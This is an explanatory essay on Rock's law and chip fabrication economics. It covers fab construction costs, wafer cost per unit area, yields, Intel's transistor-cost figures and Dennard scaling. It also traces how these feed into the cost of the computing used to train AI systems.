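# Rock's law, chip fabrication costs and the forecasting of AI training compute

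## What Rock's law says, and what stayed stable

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of building a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years, which is growth of about 19 percent a year, or a factor of 32 in twenty years. It is named after Arthur Rock, who helped fund the chip maker Intel and chaired it for many years. *Moore on Moore*, a Chip Letter essay on the history of chip forecasts, also calls it Moore's second law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. According to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a cutting-edge factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and can cost $10–20 billion or more today. That growth is somewhat slower than the rule implies.

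Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. People often confuse this with a separate observation that, for decades, processing a square centimetre of silicon cost roughly the same, however fine the patterns on it became. Below, "stable wafer cost" refers to this second observation. Anyone forecasting the price of training an AI system has to keep the two apart, because rising factory costs and flat processing costs imply different price trends.

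### How a fab makes chips

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin, polished disc sliced from a bar of nearly pure silicon. Leading-edge wafers are 300 mm across, with an area of about 707 square centimetres. The factory, or fab, lays a thin film of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. It then projects ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches away the unprotected material and, where the design calls for it, fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Li (2023) describes this cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which project the light. The fab repeats the cycle for dozens of layers, until the wafer is covered in transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, with metal wiring above them. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular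 pieces called dies. A wafer can hold from a few dozen to thousands of dies.

Workers and machines test the dies and seal the good ones in protective packages. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that this last stage has become elaborate for AI chips because the package has to hold stacks of memory beside the processor. Most companies that design AI chips own no fab and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Each wafer therefore has both a wafer cost, which is what TSMC spends to process it, and a wafer price, which is what TSMC charges for it.

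Yield is the share of dies that work. In the early 1960s, only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked. Sceptics of integrated circuits multiplied these odds and concluded that, at 20 percent per transistor, only about three in a million eight-transistor chips would work. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), by the lithography engineer Chris Mack, explains that this was wrong because a defect that ruins one transistor will probably ruin the one beside it too, so the risk depends mainly on the circuit's area. The fab also processes each wafer whole, so a given etching step costs about the same however many transistors the design has. For both reasons, area is the natural unit for a fab's costs.

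Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, then determines how many transistors a buyer gets for that cost. Density rises with each process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) gives a stylised history in which each node shrank the smallest printable feature by 30 percent. This doubled density, because a square with sides 0.7 times as long covers 0.49 times the area. Engineers name nodes after lengths, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, but the names stopped matching feature sizes long ago. On 5 nm chips, for example, neighbouring transistor gates sit 48 nm apart (The Chip Letter).

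### Moore's law, Rock's law and stable wafer cost

Moore's law is about how many transistors go on a chip, but its original form was also indirectly about cost. At any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. With fewer, the maker wastes the package, and with more, the yield drops sharply. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, noticed that this number had been doubling roughly every year. It was then about 50, and he projected 65,000 by 1975.

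Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the growth apart. The annual doubling implied a rise of about 65,000 times since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", much of it the squeezing out of unused space. He thought the cleverness was nearly used up and expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This is the version most people now mean. (The popular 18-month figure, which The Chip Letter traces to Dave House of Intel, was about computer performance.)

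Moore's law alone implies nothing about what a transistor will cost. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, observes that a chip with ever more components could in principle grow to the size of a pizza, in which case the cost per component might well rise. Converting transistor counts to dollars requires knowing what the silicon costs.

Rock's law gives the price of a whole factory but not how much silicon the factory produces, so it does not supply that number either. The summary of the ICLE white paper describes Rock's law as the rule that, as chips get denser, "the cost of making them rises exponentially". Someone who read only the summary would conclude that chips themselves had become exponentially more expensive to make, but the body of the paper correctly refers to the cost of manufacturing capacity.

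Chip makers kept the cost per square centimetre of finished silicon about the same, year after year, while the transistors on it shrank, according to Mack's article in IEEE Spectrum. He credits three changes. Yields rose from around 20 percent in the 1970s to 80 or 90 percent. Wafers grew, which made every step that treats a whole wafer at once cheaper per unit of area. The machines also got much faster.

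The most quoted figure for the price of silicon per unit area is Moore's. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) compares silicon to land and puts its price at "on the order of a billion dollars an acre", which is about $25 per square centimetre, or $17,500 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. This is a selling price that covers design, packaging and profit as well as processing, so it cannot show by itself that wafer costs stayed constant. The price was also only roughly constant. Moore gave $2 billion an acre for microprocessors, $0.8 billion for memory, and "a few billion" for earlier years. A factor of two or three is small compared with the fall in the price of a transistor, which IEEE Spectrum puts at $30 down to about a billionth of a dollar in fifty years, but it is too large for a forecaster working five years ahead to ignore.

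There is less evidence on actual costs, and it shows them to be less stable. Flamm's 2021 chapter cites an industry estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, more than doubling over the period. That estimate includes the area lost to defective dies. Because a growing share of dies worked, the cost per good square centimetre rose more slowly, and Flamm treats it as approximately constant. In the 2004 paper, Flamm presents this as an inference that "seems safe to assume" given the rise in yields.

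The popular claim that cost per unit of area stayed stable holds only for working silicon, averaged over long periods. That stability depended partly on yield gains that can't be repeated, since a fab where 85 percent of dies already work can increase its output of working dies by at most about 18 percent. According to Mack, the cost per unit of area rose about 10 percent a year in the decade before 2015, and he suspected that 2015 might be the year transistors stopped getting cheaper.

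### How a dearer factory can make silicon at the same cost

Rock's law and stable wafer cost look contradictory until one divides by output. Leaving out many details, the cost of good silicon is:

cost per good cm² = (yearly write-off of the fab + yearly running costs) ÷ (wafers per year × area of a wafer × yield)

If a $1 billion fab is written off over five years, the write-off is $200 million a year. If the fab turns out 50 million good square centimetres of wafer a year, the write-off adds $4 to the cost of each one. A $2 billion successor that turns out 100 million good square centimetres a year also adds $4 to each, so fab costs can rise in line with Rock's law while wafer cost stays stable. If the new process also packs twice as many transistors into each square centimetre, the fab adds half as much to the cost of each transistor.

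Now suppose the $2 billion fab manages only the old 50 million. The factory adds $8 per square centimetre, and the doubled density does no more than cancel the increase. Everything therefore turns on whether output keeps up with the factory bill. (Wages, chemicals and electricity have to keep pace with the area too, but the logic is the same.)

Two engineers, Mack and Moore, disagree about whether equipment became productive enough to offset its rising price. According to Mack, lithography tools in 2015 cost 100 times as much as 35 years earlier but patterned wafers 100 times as fast, so the two changes cancelled. Moore (1995) wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that a typical piece of equipment cost $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. It processed no more wafers per hour, though each wafer had sixteen times the area, so equipment would cost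 about sixty times as much per square centimetre of silicon.

The two accounts cover different years and different sets of machines, which may explain some of the gap. The starting point also matters because, by Moore's description, packaging in the mid-1960s cost far more than the silicon inside. Silicon processing could therefore become much more expensive without a matching rise in the cost of the finished product. Moore said in 1995 that better yields and fuller use of equipment had been making up the difference, but that little room remained to improve either. By his numbers, at least, faster tools alone cannot have produced the stability.

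### From the factory to the training run

Engineers count the arithmetic needed to train an AI model in FLOP and rate chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. If a training run needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour and the run takes ten million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the computing costs $20 million. These numbers are invented, but the method is general. Once a forecaster has settled on the number of FLOP, the cost of the computing depends only on the price of computation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist.

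The price of computation can fall while the price of a chip rises, much as transistors got cheaper while fabs got more expensive. The price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but by Epoch AI's figures the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Several steps separate the fab from the training bill, and each has its own unit:

| Link | What one measures | What connects it to the next link |
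|---|---|---|
| Factory | Dollars to build and equip a fab | Good silicon area produced over the fab's life |
| Wafer | Dollars per square centimetre | Transistor density |
| Transistor | Dollars per transistor | Transistors per chip, plus memory and packaging |
| Chip | Dollars to produce a finished AI chip | The sellers' profit margins |
| Purchase and rental price | Dollars per chip, or per chip-hour | The speed a chip sustains in training |
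| Training run | Dollars for a given number of FLOP | |

A trend at the top of the table reaches the bottom only if nothing in between overrides it, and many things can. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and come from other companies' fabs, so even a perfect forecast of TSMC's wafer costs would not include its cost.

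The availability of computing has to be forecast separately from its price, as 2026 has shown. In May, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that Nvidia's H100 rented for more than it had several years earlier, even though newer, more efficient chips had since come out. Long-term contracts already covered so much of the output of wafers and memory that extra capacity was sometimes unavailable at any price.

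Rock's law may bear more directly on the availability of chips than on their price. A fab can cost $10 billion or more and, CNAS reports, takes two to four years to build, so its owner has to commit the money long before knowing whether demand will last. TSMC's chief executive has admitted to being "very nervous" about this, and the company's capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as orders for AI chips took off.

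## From the price of a factory to the cost of a wafer

Arthur Rock's own version of the law was about equipment. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *An evening with legendary venture capitalist Arthur Rock* (2007) gives it as "the cost of capital equipment to build semiconductors will double every four years". Applying the law to whole factories changes little, because equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a modern fab, according to an estimate that Quartz (2026) takes from the newsletter Construction Physics. The share is slightly lower at Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, where equipment accounts for $11 billion of the $17 billion cost.

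The law is harder to date. According to Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, Moore credited it to Rock, "an Intel board member", at about the time of the 1965 article on component counts. Intel did not exist until 1968, so one of those details must be wrong. The evidence from the 1990s is clearer. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore plotted the cost of a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a week for each generation of technology since 1968. He said that fabs then under construction would cost more than $2 billion and that work on a $3 billion fab would start by 1998. He was troubled that capital costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue, and had come to think that money would determine how fast chip technology advanced, however good the engineering.

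### Testing Rock's law

In the early 1970s a fab cost about $4 million, by Quartz's figures. In *Design Costs too high?*, the chip industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson recalls people complaining later that decade as the price approached $10 million. Many single machines in a fab now cost more than that. By 1997 a production line often cost more than $1 billion, according to VLSI Research's *Intel's Overlooked Advantage* (1997). Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, a page of trade-press clippings, includes a 2003 headline with a figure of $4 billion and a 2005 price of $3.0 billion for Intel's Fab 32 in Arizona. Quartz's figure for 2015 is $14 billion, the amount Samsung said that year it would spend on one very large plant.

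Going from $4 million in 1971 to $14 billion in 2015 takes one doubling every 3.7 years, so up to that point Rock's law looks good. Eleven more years at one doubling every four years should then have brought the price to:

$14 billion × 2^(11/4) ≈ $94 billion in 2026

Nobody reports paying anything like that for one fab. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* puts the cost of a typical fab, with 1,200 production tools, at about $10 billion. Quartz gives a range of $10–20 billion or more, and Semiconductor Digest cites an executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, who puts it above $20 billion. TSMC has committed $165 billion to its Arizona campus, which is to have six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Even if the fabs accounted for all of that, they would average $27.5 billion each. Quartz treats the $165 billion as a match for Rock's law, which is about the cost of a single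 fab, but the sum covers all nine facilities.

Starting from a different year changes the prediction a great deal without ever bringing it down to real prices:

| Starting year | Cost of a fab then | Rock's law prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $4 million | $55 billion |
| 1995 | $2 billion | $430 billion |
| 2005 | $3 billion | $114 billion |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $94 billion |

The 1995 row is so far off because growth had been much faster before that year than it was afterwards. From 1971 to 1995 the price doubled about every 2.7 years. From 1995 to 2026, taking $20–27.5 billion as today's price, it doubled every eight or nine. Someone who draws a single line from 1971 to 2026 gets a doubling time of about four and a half years and could easily conclude that Rock's law has roughly held all along. (All of this rests on a handful of figures, in dollars of the day, for fabs of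 very different sizes. The slowdown is too large to be an accident of that, but the exact doubling times aren't worth much.)

### Cost per unit of capacity

The price of a site depends on how big a factory the owner wants. Quartz reports that Elon Musk has proposed a $119 billion chip complex in Texas. If it goes ahead, a chart of site prices will seem to show that costs are again rising as Rock's law predicts, even if wafers cost no more to make.

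In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, Hutcheson (2010) replied to a reader who had heard a conference speaker predict $100 billion fabs. Toshiba's latest flash-memory fab cost $8.5 billion, but it could process 240,000 wafers a month, which works out to about $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Hutcheson said memory makers had been paying that rate for ten years. Depreciation (the yearly write-off of the factory) had been flat per wafer for twenty years, and it had fallen per unit of area because wafers had grown. Hutcheson called ever-rising fab costs a myth that academics keep alive by citing one another's numbers.

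Moore's 1995 chart is hard to reconcile with this view, because Moore also held capacity fixed and the cost still rose steeply. His 5,000 wafers a week come to about 22,000 a month. If the $2 billion plants of the time were that size, they cost around $9 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, more than twice Hutcheson's figure, even though the wafers were smaller. Part of the gap may exist because memory chips need fewer layers of wiring than Intel's microprocessors, and part because a very large plant has economies of scale, but these differences probably don't explain all of it. Still, both Moore and Hutcheson asked the more useful question of how much it costs to build the capacity to process a given number of wafers.

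The capital part of the cost of silicon then follows as before, with an allowance for idle machines:

capital cost per cm² = (factory cost × yearly capital charge) ÷ (wafers per year × area of a wafer × utilisation)

The yearly capital charge is the fraction of the factory's cost that the owner must recover each year. Writing off the cost evenly over five years makes the charge 20 percent, before any return to investors. Utilisation is the share of the factory's capacity in use. The result is a cost per square centimetre processed, before correcting for yield.

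With 300 mm wafers, a 20 percent yearly capital charge and 90 percent utilisation, Toshiba's fab has a charge of $1.7 billion a year and an output of 1.83 billion square centimetres. Capital therefore adds $0.93 per square centimetre, or about $660 per wafer. On the same terms, a $20 billion fab for leading-edge processors, with an assumed capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, has a charge of $4 billion a year and an output of 382 million square centimetres. Capital then adds about $10.50 per square centimetre, or $7,400 per wafer. The site costs 2.4 times as much as Toshiba's, but its capital cost per square centimetre is eleven times as high. This capital cost is inversely proportional to the assumed capacity, so a forecaster can infer very little from the price of a site without knowing its capacity.

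Utilisation matters almost as much. At 60 percent instead of 90, the same fab's capital cost rises to $15.70 per square centimetre, because the owner pays for the machines whether or not they run. VLSI Research observed in 1997 that most chip companies would therefore sell spare capacity at a loss in a downturn. Conversable Economist notes that foundries' machines are idle less often because their customers are busy at different times.

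Besides capital, the cost of a wafer includes materials (blank wafers, gases, chemicals), wages, maintenance, water and power. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* describes depreciation as the largest contributor to manufacturing cost in a production line's first five years. Quartz, however, writes that running a fab costs as much as building it. Electricity costs far less than capital. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts, by Quartz's figures. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing that much all year would cost $88 million, or about 23 cents per square centimetre in the $20 billion example.

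In a 1997 illustration, VLSI Research used a total manufacturing cost of $1,500 per wafer. On a 200 mm wafer, the standard size at the time, that would be $4.80 per square centimetre. Once the owner has written off the machines, only running costs remain in the accounts, which is a large part of why old processes stay cheap.

### What held the cost down

Wafers have grown much larger since 1959, when Fairchild, where Moore then worked, made its first planar transistors on wafers three-quarters of an inch (19 mm) across. Moore recalls showing at the time that the yield would drop to zero on anything wider, because the crystal got worse so quickly. The industry had reached 200 mm by the mid-1990s and moved to 300 mm around 2002.

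Larger wafers save the most money on steps that treat the whole wafer at once and less on lithography, where the machine exposes the wafer patch by patch. Going from 200 mm to 300 mm multiplied the area by 2.25, and New Electronics reports that a die from a mature 300 mm line cost about 30 percent less than the same die from a 200 mm line. By that figure, processing a 300 mm wafer cost about 58 percent more than processing a 200 mm wafer.

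In Flamm's account, each new process node raised the cost of processing a square centimetre, and every few years a larger wafer brought it sharply down, so that over long periods the cost rose only slightly. The cost that people remember as constant was an average over these rises and falls. The evidence is a chart that Bill Holt, Intel's chief manufacturing technologist, presented in 2005. It shows Intel's processing cost climbing from node to node and dropping back at each new wafer size, which Flamm describes as "resetting" the cost.

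Fabs also got bigger. Moore considered 5,000 wafers a week a reasonable size for a balanced plant in 1995, and fifteen years later Toshiba's fab could process eleven times as many. Production machines come in whole units and work at different speeds, so a small fab has to buy some that stand idle part of the time, while a large one can better match the number of each type to the work. Faster tools and better yields also did much to offset the rising price of fabs. Hutcheson (2003), in *Moore's Law*, used yields of 40 percent for 1980, 60 percent for 1990 and 85 percent for 2000.

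### How constant was the constant?

Flamm's figure of 5.5 percent a year for 1983–1998 compounds to a factor of 2.2, which is not constant, but correcting for inflation and yield reduces the increase. US consumer prices rose about 64 percent over the same period. Interpolation between Hutcheson's figures gives a rise in yields from about 46 percent to about 80 percent, so each processed square centimetre produced 1.74 times as much working silicon.

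| Cost in 1998 as a multiple of cost in 1983 | Per cm² processed | Per good cm² |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars of the day | 2.23 | 1.28 |
| Corrected for consumer prices | 1.36 | 0.78 |

The cost of silicon more than doubled or fell by a fifth, depending on the definition. "Roughly constant" fairly describes the cost of good silicon in nominal dollars, which rose by 1.7 percent a year. Forecasters who assume a constant wafer cost have to state which of the four definitions they are using. Hutcheson's yields are round numbers, and changing them by a few percentage points would noticeably change the results.

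There is also some doubt about what the 5.5 percent measures. Flamm applies it to all silicon processed, which would include the savings from larger wafers. New Electronics gives the same rate for the 1980s and 1990s but "for a given wafer size", in which case those savings still have to come off. Between 1983 and 1998 the leading wafer size went from 100 mm to 200 mm. If that brought savings in proportion to those from 300 mm, the cost per processed square centimetre rose only about 20 percent in dollars of the day, and the real cost of good silicon fell by more than half. (New Electronics also equates 5.5 percent a year with 12 percent per generation, which implies generations of about two years. By Flamm's account they took three until the mid-1990s.)

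Selling prices offer a rough check. Hutcheson's data for 2003 include the industry's yearly revenue and the area of silicon it used. Dividing revenue by area gives about $3.00 per square centimetre in 1971, $3.30 in 1980, $4.60 in 1990, $7.20 at the height of the boom in 2000 and $5.50 in 2002. These figures are far below Moore's $25, presumably because they cover defective dies and the cheapest components as well as microprocessors. Revenue per square centimetre rose 19 percent between 1983 and 1998, or 45 percent between 1983 and 1999, when business was better.

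If costs had really risen by a factor of 2.2, the industry's margins would have shrunk sharply. This supports New Electronics' reading, but only weakly, because average revenue includes output from older, cheaper fabs. On either reading, costs rose much less over the long run than the number of transistors per square centimetre, so the cost per transistor fell.

### The missing 450 mm wafer

The next reset should have come with 450 mm wafers. Holt's 2005 chart shows them arriving with the 22 nm node, and Moore also assumed that 450 mm would be the next size. According to New Electronics, the industry was still aiming to have 450 mm ready by 2015 when TSMC was starting up its 28 nm process. Analysts at IC Knowledge projected a saving similar to the one from 300 mm wafers.

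Intel moved to 22 nm in 2012 on 300 mm wafers, which leading-edge fabs still use. The last increase in wafer size was about 24 years ago. Without another to bring it down, the cost of processing a unit of wafer area only rises. By Intel's figures, it was about two and a half times as high in 2014 as in 2002.

Leading-edge chips were also becoming more expensive to make. Chip makers were printing with ultraviolet light of 193 nm, which can print lines only so close together in one exposure. Double patterning gets around this limit by dividing the lines between two masks, each with lines twice as far apart as on the finished chip. The fab prints one set between the lines of the other, so each wafer goes through the fab's most expensive machines twice. According to New Electronics, the fab can either accept half the output at that stage or buy twice as many machines. Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum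 in 2015 that chip makers were already considering triple and quadruple patterning.

New Electronics reported that wafer costs had been rising about 20 percent per generation in the decade before double patterning became mainstream. With a new generation every two years, that is nearly 10 percent a year, close to Mack's estimate for the decade to 2015. New Electronics also reported much steeper forecasts from the consultancy International Business Strategies, which expected a 20 nm wafer to cost 70 percent more than a 28 nm one, and a 14 nm wafer to cost 60 percent more than a 20 nm one. Together, these increases would multiply the cost of a wafer by 2.7 in two generations.

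Hutcheson's 2010 finding that depreciation per wafer stayed flat does not fit easily with the evidence above. But depreciation leaves out materials and labour, and because his benchmark was a memory fab, the finding may describe a different part of the industry.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength, which was supposed to make the extra exposures unnecessary. Mack recalls that it was due as early as 2004. Years later, New Electronics reported that an EUV machine still handled fewer than a tenth as many wafers as a conventional one.

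The machines now work in volume production. ASML's newest model costs about $380 million and the generation before it about $183 million, according to Quartz. The consultancy BCG gives lower but compatible figures of $150 million or more for the older class and about twice that for the newer one. In 1995 Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, so the price of the most advanced machine has since doubled roughly every six years. By that measure, prices have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts, even in its original form as a law about equipment.

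EUV adds less to the cost of a wafer than the price of one machine suggests, because a single EUV exposure can replace several conventional ones, along with the etching and deposition that go with each. Lithography accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of a fab, by Quartz's figures. Much of the remaining increase comes from the number of steps. BCG points out that a fab making chips with more layers needs more machines of every kind, and a bigger building to hold them, to produce the same number of wafers.

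Hutcheson, the analyst who had called rising fab costs a myth, has since changed his position on whether Moore's law is ending. In the subtitle of his 2003 talk on the law, he called reports of its death greatly exaggerated. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (October 2025), he concluded that the old way of making transistors cheaper had ended, because wafer cost per unit of area was now rising faster than transistor density.

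## How density turned steady wafer costs into cheaper transistors

The cost of making a transistor is the cost of the silicon it takes up. Flamm writes this as an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (silicon area ÷ number of transistors)

The first factor is wafer cost per unit of area, corrected for yield, and the second is the inverse of transistor density. If usable silicon costs $10 per square centimetre and each square centimetre holds 100 million transistors, a million transistors cost ten cents. The identity leaves out packaging and testing, which Flamm could ignore because fabrication made up most of the cost of a chip.

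### Where 21 and 30 percent a year come from

Suppose that the cost of good silicon stays constant and that each new process node halves the area of a transistor. Each node then halves the cost of a transistor, and the yearly rate depends only on how often nodes arrive:

one node every three years: 1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21 percent cheaper each year

one node every two years: 1 − 0.5^(1/2) ≈ 29 percent cheaper each year

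Over a decade, transistors become 10 times cheaper if a new node arrives every three years and 32 times cheaper if one arrives every two. Flamm partly credits the mid-1990s switch from three-year to two-year nodes to Sematech, a consortium of US chip makers that got equipment and materials suppliers to work to a common timetable, though competition from Korea and Taiwan also encouraged the faster schedule.

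Actual prices fell faster than this. In the 2004 paper, Flamm found that memory chips and microprocessors of constant quality got about 30 percent cheaper each year from 1974 to 1995, when three-year nodes should have given 21 percent. For memory, the explanation is better design. Each generation stored four times as many bits, and finer lines alone would have required a chip twice the size, but designers got by with one about 1.4 times the size. The cost per bit therefore fell to 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35 of its old level in three years, which is 30 percent a year. (Flamm admits that the close match is no great surprise, because the 1.4 itself comes from memory chips.)

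In the late 1990s, prices fell by more than 60 percent a year. Two-year nodes and clever design together could explain a decline of only about 41 percent a year. Flamm attributed the rest to temporary causes, such as fiercer competition, and expected the extra decline to fade, which it did. Anyone who inferred manufacturing costs from prices in those years would have badly overestimated how fast costs were falling.

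### Intel's figures for 2002–2014

Chip makers rarely publish their costs. Holt (2015), in *Advancing Moore's Law*, a presentation to Intel's investors, showed all three terms of the identity on charts, with each set to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm measured the points on the charts with software:

| Year | Node | Wafer cost per unit of area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor | Yearly change in cost per transistor |
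|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 | −18% |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 | −16% |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 | −15% |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −16% |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −14% |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 | −22% |

By these figures, wafer costs had stopped holding steady well before 2014. The cost of processing a given area rose by about 8 percent a year, and the last node alone added 29 percent. But transistors kept getting cheaper because they shrank. One made in 2014 took up about a twenty-third of the area of one made in 2002 and cost about a ninth as much.

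If the area per transistor had halved six times at constant wafer cost, the cost of a transistor would have fallen to 1/64 of its starting value, or 0.016. Intel's figure of 0.11 is about seven times that. Rising wafer costs, which get most of the attention, explain a factor of 2.5. The remaining, slightly larger factor of 2.8 comes from density, because the area per transistor shrank by 38 percent instead of 50 at most nodes. Flamm attributes this to the wiring between transistors, which grew more complex and took up space.

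Flamm finds it "puzzling" that the area per transistor in these figures fell by the same 38 percent at five nodes in a row. He suspects that Intel drew a long-run trend instead of averaging what its factories had produced. Holt's slide calls the figures an estimate, "subject to change".

Intel's figures for the cost of a transistor had already changed once, from a series that showed Moore's law slowing down in 2012 to one that showed it speeding up in 2015. In the 2012 series, which Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, presented to investors, the cost fell by 28 to 30 percent a year between the 90 nm and 45 nm nodes and by about 18 percent a year after that. In Holt's 2015 version, the cost fell by 13 to 18 percent a year throughout that period and then faster at 14 nm. The total fall from 90 nm to 22 nm is 89 percent in Otellini's series and 74 percent in Holt's.

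Flamm's explanation is that Intel stopped dividing the area of real chips by their transistor counts and adopted a theoretical measure that ignores the extra room wiring needs. This could well explain the good result at 14 nm. It is less clear why the change would make the earlier nodes look worse than they did in 2012, since ignoring the wiring should make them look better too.

ITRS (2013), the chip industry's joint technology roadmap, gives some support for the level of Intel's density figures, but not for their regularity. It puts the growth in density of actual products at 1.6 times per node, which is equivalent to a 38 percent cut in area. But in the roadmap, growth slows to that rate only in 2007, after a long period of doubling, while Holt's charts show that rate from 2004. Transistors got cheaper at every node in both of Intel's series, but the two differ by a factor of 2.3 on how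 much cheaper they got between 2004 and 2012, which adds a lot of uncertainty to any forecast based on them.

### How much wafer costs can rise

A new node makes transistors cheaper only if density rises by a larger factor than wafer cost:

new cost per transistor ÷ old cost = growth factor of wafer cost per good area ÷ growth factor of density

If both double, as EE Journal (2017) points out, the cost of a transistor stays where it was. Intel's density grew by a factor of 1.6 at most nodes, so wafer costs could have risen by anything up to 61 percent without making transistors more expensive. The largest rise before 14 nm was 18 percent. (Chip makers and their customers have disagreed since about 2012 over whether the nodes after 28 nm pass the same test.)

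Wafer cost and transistor density are linked. Holt's *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward* (2016) acknowledges that wafer costs had begun to rise faster and argues that Intel offset this with unusually large gains in density, partly through multiple patterning. But multiple patterning also helped make wafers more expensive. A forecast that assumes both cheap wafers and rapid density gains may therefore describe a process that nobody can build.

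Breaking even is a low bar, because an industry whose transistors merely stop getting more expensive has little reason to keep building new fabs. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law 101*, works from a stricter condition. Moore had said that the industry's growth would not suffer as long as the cost per transistor fell by at least 30 percent with each doubling. Twice as many transistors at 0.7 times the cost each come to:

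2 × 0.7 = 1.4

The cost of a given area of silicon, including the fab, materials and labour, can therefore rise by 40 percent for each doubling of density. The cost of a whole wafer can rise further if yields improve or wafers get larger. If wafer costs rise by 40 to 100 percent per doubling, transistors still get cheaper, but more slowly than Moore thought the industry needed.

Hutcheson assumes that each node doubles density. Intel's nodes usually multiply it by only 1.6, which reduces the allowable rise in wafer costs per node, so it is safer to count doublings than nodes. Intel's density doubled about four and a half times between 2002 and 2014, and its wafer costs rose by about 22 percent per doubling, well below the limit.

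By 2020 the industry had lowered its targets. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), part of the roadmap that succeeded ITRS, called for a new node every two to three years that would cut area by at least 30 percent, raise wafer cost by less than 30 percent, and reduce the cost of a die for the same circuit by 15 percent. Meeting the first two targets does not guarantee the third. A die with 0.7 times the area on a wafer that costs 1.3 times as much is only 9 percent cheaper, so to save 15 percent a chip maker has to limit the rise in wafer cost to about 21 percent or shrink the die further.

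Two such nodes roughly double density and make the circuit 28 percent cheaper, which is close to Moore's condition, but the doubling now takes four to six years. A saving of 15 percent every two to three years is 5 to 8 percent a year, compared with the 21 to 29 percent that Flamm derived for the years of steady halving.

Delays have the same effect. Holt projected in 2015 that Intel's 10 nm process would make transistors 41 percent cheaper than at 14 nm. Over the planned interval of a little more than three years, that is a decline of about 15 percent a year. (Flamm gives 21 percent, apparently from counting one year too few.) The first 10 nm products arrived about two years late, which cuts the annual decline to just under 10 percent even if Intel fully met its cost target.

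### The end of free speed

Smaller transistors used to be faster and to need less power as well. The rules for this are known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked them out with colleagues in the early 1970s. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to reach a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Shrinking every dimension to 0.7 times its old size, and the voltage with it, has these effects:

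- Energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of its old level.
- Switching takes 0.7 times as long, so the clock that paces the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- Power per transistor falls to 0.34 × 1.4, or about half.

Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, but the chip gave off no more heat per square centimetre than before. Buyers of computing got faster transistors as well as cheaper ones. With wafer costs constant, a node that doubled the transistors per dollar and ran each one 1.4 times as fast gave 2.8 times as much switching per dollar.

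Engineers never followed the rules exactly. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) show in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that the industry lowered voltages more slowly than dimensions, roughly in proportion to the square root of the transistor's length. Then voltages nearly stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which must fall with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But lowering the threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. At high operating temperatures, lowering it by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage about tenfold.

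At the 90 nm node, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power in fast chips. Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering the supply and threshold voltages again would raise the total power needed for a given performance. If the supply voltage stays fixed while dimensions shrink and clocks speed up, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. After two generations, the heat is four times as high, which is more than ordinary cooling can remove.

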